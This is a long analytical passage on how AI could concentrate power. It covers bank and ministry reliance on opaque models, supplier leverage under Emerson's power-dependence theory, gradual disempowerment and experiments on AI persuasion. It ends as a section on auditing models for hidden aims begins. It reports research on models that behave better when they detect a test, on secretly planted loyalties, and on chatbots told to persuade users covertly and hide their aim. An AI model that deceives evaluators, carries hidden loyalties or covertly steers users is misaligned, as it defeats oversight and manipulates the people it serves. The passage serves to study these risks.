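Suppose that neither a bank nor a loan applicant can find out why a model refused the loan, and that nobody gave the model a hidden aim. The bank has no information advantage, but it may still have deniability. The applicant loses if they must prove that the refusal was unfair, but the bank loses if it must justify the refusal. Cofone and Strandburg's proposal would therefore make this kind of opacity much less valuable to the bank.

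Müller writes that people cannot be responsible for what they cannot know, but he also observes that criminal courts consider what a person should have known. By that standard, ignorance is a poor excuse for a bank that chose to rely on a model it could not explain, and a worse one for a bank that avoided running an obvious test. Deniability is also less useful to the bank than knowledge. It can help the bank escape blame or keep a benefit that arose by accident, but it does not help the bank steer the model towards a particular outcome.

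An organisation can benefit from a model's opacity and also be vulnerable to it. A bank that rents its model can tell applicants that the system decided. But the bank may know no more than its applicants about what the developer trained the model to do, and the developer may be able to steer the bank.

Deep opacity can also endanger the controller. A model that behaves better when it detects a test can mislead its own developer as well as outside evaluators. A secret loyalty could also harm company leaders, since Forethought lists senior employees and foreign adversaries among those who might benefit from one.

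Even the person who plants a loyalty cannot be sure what the model has learned. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical attempt to make a model quietly favour North Korea's views on a few topics. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general, which would give the plan away. In one experiment, models that researchers had trained only on insecure code similarly went on to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans. However, the narrow loyalties that researchers have planted so far have mostly worked as intended, so this unpredictability may not protect anyone for long. But whoever plants a loyalty will want a way to check that it worked, and investigators might be able to use the same method to detect it.

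In the worst case, someone hands power to AI systems that they believe are loyal, but the systems have some other aim. Everyone then loses, including the person who handed over power. The LessWrong essay suggests that many would still accept a 90% risk of this outcome for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

### Are people any easier to inspect?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold AI to an unrealistic standard. People often do not know what drove their decisions and make up plausible reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues would ask AI systems for the kind of reasons people give each other, without insisting on an account of the systems' inner workings. Judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision. According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society,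 Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people accept this because they overestimate how well they understand human decisions.

Hill replies in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that although human minds are opaque, we know roughly which mistakes and prejudices to expect from them, because they are broadly alike and change slowly. AI systems vary a lot and change quickly, and they may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for.

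Rost replies that it is reasonable to trust a human expert whose reasoning you cannot follow, because other experts check and criticise that person's work, but that the most advanced AI has no such peers. That last claim seems too strong when several companies have models of similar ability. A ministry could give the same bids to models from three companies and investigate any disagreement. The models are unlikely to share a secret loyalty unless one principal has compromised them all.

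For questions of power, it matters how many people have to cooperate. A minister who wanted a thousand officials to favour one bidder would have to involve many of them, and any of those could refuse or talk to a journalist. Forethought notes that soldiers have often refused to help with coups and that whistleblowers make corporate misconduct riskier. By contrast, a single line in a system prompt can affect every decision a model makes, and very few people need to know about it.

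In one respect, though, AI is easier to inspect than people. A tester can give a model the same application a thousand times and change only the applicant's sex, which nobody can do with a judge. This makes up for much of the deep opacity, but the tester needs access to the version of the model that people use, and the controller usually decides who gets that access.

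## Theory: how dependence gives leverage

A ministry that suspects its supplier's model of favouring certain bidders can demand to test it and threaten to leave if the supplier refuses. The threat is weak if the ministry has no alternative.

### Emerson's rule

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treated power as a feature of relationships. He objected to calling people powerful without saying over whom, since someone may dominate one acquaintance and obey another. He proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants the things A can provide or block, and falls as those things become easier for B to get elsewhere, after allowing for the trouble and expense of switching. Emerson did not specify how the two factors combine, because he thought only observation could show this.

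Emerson defined A's power over B as the resistance from B that A could overcome. This power can extend well beyond whatever made B dependent. In one of his examples, a person draws someone who depends on them for love and respect into crime. A ministry that depends on a company for its software might similarly give way to that company on data protection or tax.

Dependence usually runs in both directions, and one side's "power advantage" is how much more the other side depends on it. When dependence is equal, each side may still have a great deal of control over the other. Emerson gives the example of two children who are each other's only playmates and take turns choosing the game. A third child then moves into the neighbourhood and befriends only one of them. The child with two playmates now needs the old friend less, and Emerson expects that child to start getting their way more often,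 even if neither of the original two understands why. Similarly, an AI supplier that signs a new customer needs each existing customer a little less.

### What a supplier can demand

A supplier's leverage is the most it can demand before the customer would rather leave. Suppose an AI service is worth 100 a year to an agency, after the normal fee. A rival service would be worth 80, and switching to it would cost 30 once, in money, time and lost work. In the first year, leaving would give the agency 80 − 30 = 50, which is 50 less than staying. If the agency considers only that year, it will accept demands that leave it up to 50 worse off, whether the supplier wants a higher fee, access to data or a softer line on regulation.

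Over a longer period, the switching cost matters less, because the agency would pay the 30 only once, while the rival's lower quality would cost it 20 every year. Over five years, an agency that plans ahead will give up at most 5 × 20 + 30 = 130. An agency that budgets one year at a time might give up 50 every year, or 250 in total, because each year the switching cost seems a good reason to stay.

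Suppose the agency's staff gradually lose the skill to use the rival service well, so that the rival service is worth only 50 to the agency. (How quickly people lose such skills is a question for experiments.) Leaving would then give the agency just 20 in the first year, and the supplier could extract up to 80. The five-year limit would rise from 130 to 280, or to only 160 if the staff could relearn the skill within a year. So a loss of skill gives the supplier far more leverage when the skill takes a long time to relearn.

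These figures are upper limits, and the supplier would also lose something if the agency left. Suppose it would lose 10, because it could sell the same computing capacity to someone else for nearly as much. Staying together then saves the two sides 60 in the first year, 50 for the agency and 10 for the supplier. If they bargain and split this benefit equally, each ends up 30 better off than if they had separated. The agency then hands over 20, which is half of the supplier's power advantage.

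| Agency's situation | Agency's first-year loss if they separate | Supplier's loss | What the agency hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff; easy for the supplier to replace | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Skilled staff; hard to replace | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Lost skills; easy to replace | 80 | 10 | 35 |
| Lost skills; hard to replace | 80 | 50 | 15 |

If the supplier stood to lose more than the agency, the agency could demand concessions instead. Large customers can try this, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026, but small customers usually can't. A supplier with thousands of small customers is likely to publish terms that each can only accept or reject, in which case the ceiling is a better guide than the equal split.

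The supplier also has to know roughly how much it can demand. If it demands 60 from an agency that will tolerate only 50, the agency leaves and both lose. Usage logs could help the supplier estimate this limit, because they may show how many tasks the agency now runs through the model and whether it is still trying out rivals.

### How the weaker side can restore the balance

Emerson thought that lopsided relationships are unstable. The stronger party tends to use its advantage, which gives the weaker party a reason to change the relationship. Since each side's dependence has two factors, the weaker party has four ways to do this.

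The agency can reduce the supplier's leverage by using AI for fewer tasks. Halving the number of tasks would roughly halve all the figures in the example, including the supplier's leverage, but the agency would also lose half the benefit. Finding alternatives usually means giving up less. If the agency kept a second supplier's service connected, so that switching cost 5 instead of 30, the first-year ceiling would fall from 50 to 25. This would be worthwhile if the spare connection cost less than the concessions it prevented.

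The weaker party can also make the stronger one want more from the relationship. Emerson was mostly thinking of status, which is easy to give and highly valued by many people. For example, a health ministry could let a supplier advertise it as a customer, and the supplier would then lose some prestige if the ministry left.

Finally, the weaker parties can form a coalition, which takes away the stronger party's alternatives. Emerson's example is organised labour. If every hospital in a country bought AI through one purchasing body, a supplier that lost the contract could not replace it by selling to another hospital there. Such a coalition is hard to hold together, though, because the supplier can offer individual hospitals a better deal to leave.

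Emerson distinguished all of these from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. An agency's staff might come to think that the supplier's terms are sensible, which to an outsider could look like customer satisfaction. Complying would then be easier, but the agency would be just as exposed to the next demand.

Emerson's own evidence came from small groups. In two experiments, people conformed more to a group when they wanted more from it, and less when other groups would accept them. These results support the direction of his rule, but small groups are very different from governments and software companies.

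### Trade partners and network hubs

The economist Albert Hirschman had applied similar reasoning to countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). By the late 1930s, Bulgaria was selling more than half its exports to Germany but made up only a percent or two of Germany's trade. Stopping trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany, so Germany could gain influence without actually stopping it. Hirschman called this the "influence effect".

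Good trade terms make the effect stronger because the smaller country has more to lose. Exporters who rely on the trade may also press their own government to stay friendly with the larger country. An AI company that offers a government a very cheap service could gain influence in the same way, and officials who have built their work around the service might defend it.

Hirschman also described a "supply effect", in which a country uses trade to build up resources and make itself less vulnerable. A commentary on interest.co.nz compares this to countries today that stockpile rare earths and try to become self-sufficient in semiconductors.

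Hirschman's influence effect concerns pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that the shape of a whole network can give some states lasting power over others. Many economic networks develop hubs that carry most of the traffic, because newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections and a network becomes more useful as more people join. The firms at the centre also learn more than anyone else, which attracts more partners. Businesses built these hubs for efficiency and profit, but governments with authority over them can use them for other purposes.

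Farrell and Newman describe two such uses. In the "panopticon effect", a state collects information that passes through a hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. Before the First World War, Britain's central place in trade, finance and insurance let its military planners see where strategic goods were going. In the "chokepoint effect", a state stops others from using the hub, or penalises them for doing so.

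To gain leverage from a hub, a state needs legal authority over it and domestic institutions that let the state use that authority. The United States and its allies had both for SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international transfers, so together they could watch transfers and cut banks off. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information, but in 2019 it had no institutions for ordering them to cut off whole countries.

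The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected networks to develop several hubs and become less lopsided over time. Farrell and Newman reply that the most important networks have become more centralised. They accept that their argument does not apply to ordinary commodities with many sellers and no shared infrastructure.

AI services probably fall somewhere between SWIFT and an ordinary commodity in the leverage they give their suppliers. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence in terms of any "actor" with a useful position in a network, so a company could qualify. An AI company that serves hundreds of agencies may be able to read their prompts and can suspend their accounts. But a bank that leaves SWIFT loses its easiest connection to all the other banks, whereas an agency can change its AI model without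 others having to switch too. The comparison with SWIFT fits chip makers and cloud hosts better, because many rival AI companies rely on the same few. It also fits governments with authority over AI companies. A foreign ministry that rents an American model depends on the company's goodwill and, indirectly, on the US government's.

### When rulers and owners stop needing people

Under Emerson's rule, a party can also gain power by needing others less. A ruler who needs taxes and soldiers has to offer something to the people who supply them. If machines could supply both, the ruler could offer much less.

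*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could have this effect on states, economies and cultures. It describes two ways people keep these systems working roughly in their interests. People can act deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The systems also need human work and thought to function, which gives those who run them a reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this second influence because we have never seen a society without it.

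The argument is clearest for states. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that governments became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. They needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, so they had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. If AI did most of the work, however, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits. If it also ran surveillance and weapons, they would have less to fear from mutiny or protest. Elections might continue, but a government would risk much less by taking away voters' rights.

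Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and workers receive about 60% of that output. Firms mostly make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI replaced that work, workers would lose most of their income and their ability to strike. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people live well on investments or state payments but control a shrinking share of the economy, and a worse one in which people can no longer compete with AI systems for land and energy. They also expect people to stop learning skills that AI seems likely to take over, which would make it harder to do without AI, as the loss of skill did in the example of the agency.

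The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems came to write, recommend and even consume much of the content in circulation, harmful ideas could survive without human followers. This is possible, but many harmful ideas have lasted for centuries with human followers, so it is unclear how much protection people would lose.

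Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one of these systems to correct another may only move the problem from one system to the other. If a government taxed AI companies and shared out the money, for instance, it would no longer depend on its citizens for taxes, and they would depend on it for their income. In terms of the earlier example, citizens would have only one supplier, and switching would mean emigrating. Owning shares might help, but Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that ownership does not guarantee lasting power when growth is fast. The English landed aristocracy owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

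Kulveit and colleagues worry most about a future in which nobody is in control. But the same changes could first strengthen the people who control AI. A president with automated police or a company owner with automated staff would need fewer people to cooperate with them.

Some of this influence could shift before AI can fully replace people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people working alone will first have to compete with people who use AI assistants. If the assistants pull their users' work away from what those users value, but the users still outcompete everyone else because they are faster, economically and culturally important work will drift in the same direction. If the assistants' controller chose that direction, the controller gains influence over work that other people appear to be doing.

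### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument, more directly about powerful people. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than others. A government that relies on oil income, which political scientists call a rentier state, gets less in return for educating its citizens or helping them prosper. Drago and Laine expect AI that can do most or all human work to put governments and companies in the same position. An earlier essay by Drago compares such AI to coal or oil rather than to the plough or the computer, because only very wealthy organisations could develop it and a few of them would control it.

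The curse is a set of incentives, and people sometimes act against their incentives. Drago said on the Limitless Podcast that the powerful would not necessarily stop caring about ordinary people. *The Intelligence Curse* also argues that the outcome is avoidable, and calls for technology that keeps people economically useful and for stronger democratic institutions.

The comparison with oil states is helpful but easy to overstate. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses it to urge governments to tax AI now, before they lose their reasons to look after their citizens. It also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on subsidies and public-sector jobs for citizens while giving them little political say. Norway has a lot of oil and remains one of the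 world's strongest democracies, probably because it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

Oil income seems to threaten people's influence more than their living standards, and good institutions can protect both. But the comparison with oil may understate the danger of AI. Oil can pay for soldiers and officials but can't replace them, so a Gulf monarch still has to worry about whether the army will obey. Drago and Laine consider AI that could also do the work of soldiers and officials.

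### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In his view, both include plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse and none that slows it down, and both treat technology as the driving force and people as onlookers.

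Some historical examples support Jedlička's argument. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. People have already resisted AI through strikes, hunger strikes and attempts to corrupt its training data. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy.

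People also react to what they expect to happen. A bank can fail because its customers believe that it will. Jedlička argues that fear of superhuman AI could similarly lead people to restrict or redirect the technology before it arrives, a turning point he calls a "social singularity". Predicting disempowerment could therefore help to prevent it.

This is a fair criticism of any scenario in which people lose influence smoothly everywhere. One reply from defenders of the gradual view is that Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, though they are pessimistic about it. They ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both governments and public opinion. They also propose countermeasures, including limits on AI's autonomy, taxes on AI revenue and AI delegates that represent people's interests.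 But they fear that limits on AI would work only for a while, because a company or country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind those that do not.

Emerson's rule suggests a stronger reply. Most peaceful resistance works because someone needs the people who resist. When American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, the studios could not easily make new shows without them. If AI could write equally good scripts, the same strike would do the studios little harm. Protest may therefore be most effective well before the harm from AI is obvious. The disagreement is largely about whether people will win lasting protections while governments and companies still need them. Jedlička's idea of a social singularity gives some reason for hope, because people who act on their expectations act early. His historical examples are less encouraging, since he concedes that the machine-breakers'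 direct impact was often short-lived.

Conflict might not spread power more widely. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts it. The Chinese government's control over AI might soften AI's effects on workers, but that control would keep decisions with very few people. His argument therefore casts more doubt on a smooth decline than on the concentration of power.

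Both sides propose mechanisms but don't estimate their strength. Jedlička says his framework is not a complete predictive model, and nobody has yet measured how quickly governments become less responsive as their need for workers falls.

Kulveit and colleagues also claim that the loss could become effectively irreversible, but that claim needs a separate argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that low influence at one moment is different from permanent loss, since people often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further, arguing that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems at all. Patients, for example, can refuse an operation or look for another surgeon, even though they don't direct the surgeon's hands.

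The best argument for irreversibility is that people could lose their influence and their means of winning it back at the same time. A legislature that had delegated its drafting to AI could take the work back if it still had competent staff and could enforce its decisions. If the staff had gone and the police were automated, it might still have the legal right to take the work back but no practical way to do it.

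## Experiments: can the owner of an AI assistant change what users think?

People who control an AI assistant might use it to win over users who would otherwise resist them. Researchers have tested this by telling assistants to favour one side of an issue and measuring what users think afterwards. The assistants are very persuasive when someone sets out to discuss the issue with them, but much less so when it only comes up occasionally in everyday use.

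### Persuasion in a single conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular stance, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people about 9 points, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, 36 to 42% of the original effect remained.

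The researchers also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change to the model | Extra shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
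| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from post-training. That difference is larger than the 3.2-point gain that Hackenburg and colleagues predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Information about the user did surprisingly little to make the models more persuasive, given how much theorists worry about companies that know their users' weaknesses. But the models had only each person's opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and political party. An assistant that remembers years of conversations would have much more information about its user.

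Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, but the claims also became less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would move people by 16 points, or by 26 if they initially disagreed, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

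Much of a model's persuasiveness comes from post-training, not just from its size, so the richest developers aren't the only ones who can build a persuasive model. But a developer with a better post-training method can keep it to itself, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this could concentrate power further. They also made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, just by having a second model choose among its drafts. The second model was a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on 56,283 conversations with people whose change of opinion they had measured. A newcomer could probably pay for this, but would find it much harder to get millions of people to talk to its model, as an established company's users already do.

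Conversations with AI models can change people's actions as well as their stated opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another. Of eight persuasion strategies, using facts and evidence was among the best at changing people's minds but the worst at getting signatures. Most of the signatures gained came from people who already agreed with the petition, so a controller might gain more by mobilising supporters than by converting opponents. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 also beat a professional canvassing firm at getting people to give to charity.

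A company might care more about sales than about users' opinions. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a search page put sponsored books near the top, 22% of people chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61% did, and fewer than a quarter of those users reported noticing any bias. Telling the chatbot to hide its aim as well reduced the share to 41%, which roughly halved the gain over chance.

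### Suggestions while people write

An assistant can also influence people who never ask for its opinion. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing tab. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour the tests.

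On a five-point scale, people who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote unaided. About 30% of those who saw the suggestions accepted none of them, and their views shifted too. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so the arguments alone do not explain the effect.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded people's views weeks earlier, so they could see that those views had shifted. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most denied that the AI had influenced them. The researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand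 and told others about it afterwards, but neither made any difference.

A half-point shift is large for something so easy to ignore. But the researchers measured it right after participants wrote the essay, and nobody knows how long it lasts. The participants were also writing about a political question, which most people rarely do in their emails.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In these experiments, the researchers decided what people would discuss, write about or shop for. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something much closer to what a company could secretly do to its own users. They built a chatbot service on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, with web search, voice and other standard features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After participants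 had used it for about four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

One group of 1,422 people used an assistant whose system prompt included an instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The assistant was to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the same assistant without this instruction. After eight weeks, one of these two groups (632 people) also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

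The hidden instruction moved people's views by 0.05 points on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations). Velez and colleagues also estimated that if a payment of 1,500 dollars a month were on the ballot, the hidden instruction would change the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The effect was small mainly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the hidden-persuasion group. The researchers then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered the subject, and the assistant raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations. An assistant would have fewer chances to raise most other political subjects. Velez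 and colleagues had chosen basic income because it fits into conversations about jobs, money and AI. Immigration appeared in only 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

The rarity of the arguments does not fully explain the small effect. Among people who heard the assistant argue its side at least once because of the instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068. People whose usual topics gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further. Passing remarks probably do not persuade people much. The hidden arguments took up about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. When Velez and colleagues paid people on the same platform to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to praise it, their views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained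 three weeks later.

However, the tenfold gap between open and hidden persuasion is somewhat misleading, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many people in the hidden group had last heard about basic income days or weeks earlier. If the effect of the open conversation faded as fast as that of the conversations with GPT-4o, about 0.14 would remain after a month, which is four times the effect of the hidden instruction. Velez and colleagues had planned a later survey that could have checked this, but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small.

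The hidden instruction also made people in that group slightly more likely to call the assistant biased or to feel that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. During the experiment, though, they used it as much as everyone else. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that pushed harder would be easier to catch and would lose customers. This is plausible where people can easily switch to another assistant, but less reassuring for someone whose employer chose the assistant or whose work depends on it.

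The experiment covered one issue on one platform, with paid users who knew that they might see persuasive material. Persuasion was probably easier than usual in some ways, since few Americans have firm views on basic income and the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. It was harder in others, because the instruction was restrained, unlike whatever led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in May 2025, and the researchers did not train the models to be persuasive. A shift of 1 point could decide a close election, but the uncertainty around that estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the real effect on votes might be zero. Still, this is the best evidence so far on what a company could achieve with one hidden line in a system prompt, and it suggests that the power to change voters' minds this way is modest.

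### Do warnings help?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Days before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* whether this knowledge protects people. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a campaign's policy. The chatbot moved participants' views by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Participants learned nothing new from the label, because at least 98% of them knew they were talking to an AI anyway.

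A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to conceal its goal. This cut the shift to 6.3 points. But such a disclosure works only if the chatbot's owner provides accurate information, and an owner with a secret aim has a strong reason to lie.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Warning people that developers and others can prompt chatbots to persuade or manipulate, and that chatbots may present information selectively, reduced persuasion by 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for did not clearly add to the protection. A school or regulator could therefore give a useful warning without knowing what any particular company is doing. The warnings had no significant effect on people's trust in AI in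 general. But people read them just before the conversation, and the warnings may work less well weeks later or after many repetitions.

Warnings can also protect mistaken beliefs. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct the economic misconceptions of 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest version of this message reduced persuasion by 28%, and the share of people who completely changed their minds fell from 34% to 22%. A politician could use the same tactic to discredit an assistant that contradicts them, whether or not it is biased.

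| Situation | Message | Effect on the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Political conversation (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | This is an AI | No reduction |
| Political conversation (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | This is an AI, and these are its instructions | Reduced by about half |
| Political conversation (Orchinik and Rand) | AI can have hidden motives and be selective | Reduced by 48% |
| Correcting misconceptions (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | ChatGPT is biased against your party | Reduced by 28% |
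| Choosing a book (Salvi and colleagues) | The chatbot will promote some books, which carry a label | 56% chose a sponsored book instead of 61%, possibly by chance |
| Writing with autocomplete (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | The AI is biased | No reduction |

### Why warnings failed for autocomplete

In a conversation, people who have been warned can argue back. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who had read their strongest warning message wrote more and pushed back more, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants reported arguing back more when they knew the chatbot's instructions.

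An autocomplete suggestion, by contrast, appears in the middle of a person's own sentence. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, suggests that the AI's framing anchors their thinking while they are still forming ideas. When they reword a suggestion, they mix that framing with their own tone and experiences. Afterwards they may adjust their opinion to fit the essay, or infer their opinion from it. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that their experiments could not distinguish between such explanations.

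People may also fail to notice that anything has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants said they trusted user reviews more than AI summaries, but the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as participants thought. These participants were already sceptical of AI, so making them more sceptical would not help much.

The wording of the autocomplete warnings may have mattered too. Science News describes one as similar to ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes, which doesn't mention anyone's motives. But Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying they told people the AI would be biased, "and nothing helped". The second experiment could also have missed a small benefit from the warnings because it divided 1,097 people among several groups, though it probably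 would not have missed one as large as in the political conversations.

The "Sponsored" label probably failed for the simpler reason that few people have an opinion to defend about a novel they have never heard of, and a sponsored book may be as enjoyable as any other.

The theory of persuasion doesn't settle whether users resemble the ministry that believes its adviser or the one that knows the adviser is biased, but these results help to answer that question. Users who already allowed for hidden motives would learn little from a reminder of them. Since a reminder roughly halves the effect of a political conversation, many users apparently allow for them too little. Warned users still change their minds somewhat, but that can be reasonable when a chatbot gives them a good argument.

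### Omission, long-term use and officials

The assistants in these experiments mostly added something, such as an argument or a recommendation, but a controller could also have an assistant leave things out. The closest evidence on this is *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), in which 2,004 people looked at mock search pages. When the summaries stressed either benefits or harms, people's attitudes and policy preferences shifted to match. An assistant that never mentioned a particular policy would be harder to study, and users would have nothing to object to.

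It is also hard to know how an assistant would influence users if nobody had deliberately biased it. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to six leading models, most of them about policy proposals, without telling the models to persuade anyone. They still changed people's views, with little difference between models. Views tended to shift in the same direction as in deliberative polls, where citizens hear from experts on several sides and discuss the issues in groups. Unlike those polls, the conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. An assistant's influence can therefore be fairly benign, and a controller could hide a small bias within it.

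Hidden persuasion might have more effect if it covered many issues. Velez and colleagues report that Anthropic found about 6% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, policy or social issues. A general slant could affect all of these conversations, but Velez and colleagues expect that outside testers would catch it more easily because it would show up in so many answers. Nobody has measured whether small shifts on dozens of issues add up to a different vote.

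People may use the same assistant for years, but the longest of these experiments lasted eight weeks. Its weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of hidden persuasion was growing. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), the effects of a single chatbot conversation had disappeared by the follow-up. Both results are evidence against the idea that small influences simply accumulate, but they are weak evidence about people who grow up with an assistant and learn about politics mostly from it.

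The participants were also ordinary members of the public. An official who asks an assistant to compare two policies has already raised the subject, which removes the main obstacle to hidden persuasion. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues somewhat closer to this situation. Participants divided up a budget after talking to a politically biased model, and their allocations moved towards its bias even when they supported the other party. Recognising the bias did little to protect them. Officials could be harder to sway, because they usually know their subject better than these participants did and have colleagues who may disagree with them. But a supplier that wanted a particular contract would need to persuade only the few people who award it.

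## Experiments: can outsiders find out whose interests a model serves?

An official who suspects an AI assistant of favouring one supplier could ask an independent auditor to examine it. Researchers test how well such audits work by planting an aim in a model and seeing whether people or AI agents can discover it. They often can, but success depends heavily on what the auditors can see and on how the aim got into the model.

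### The first auditing game

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden aim, and other teams with different levels of access to the model try to find it. Unlike a real audit, the game has a known right answer. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known example.

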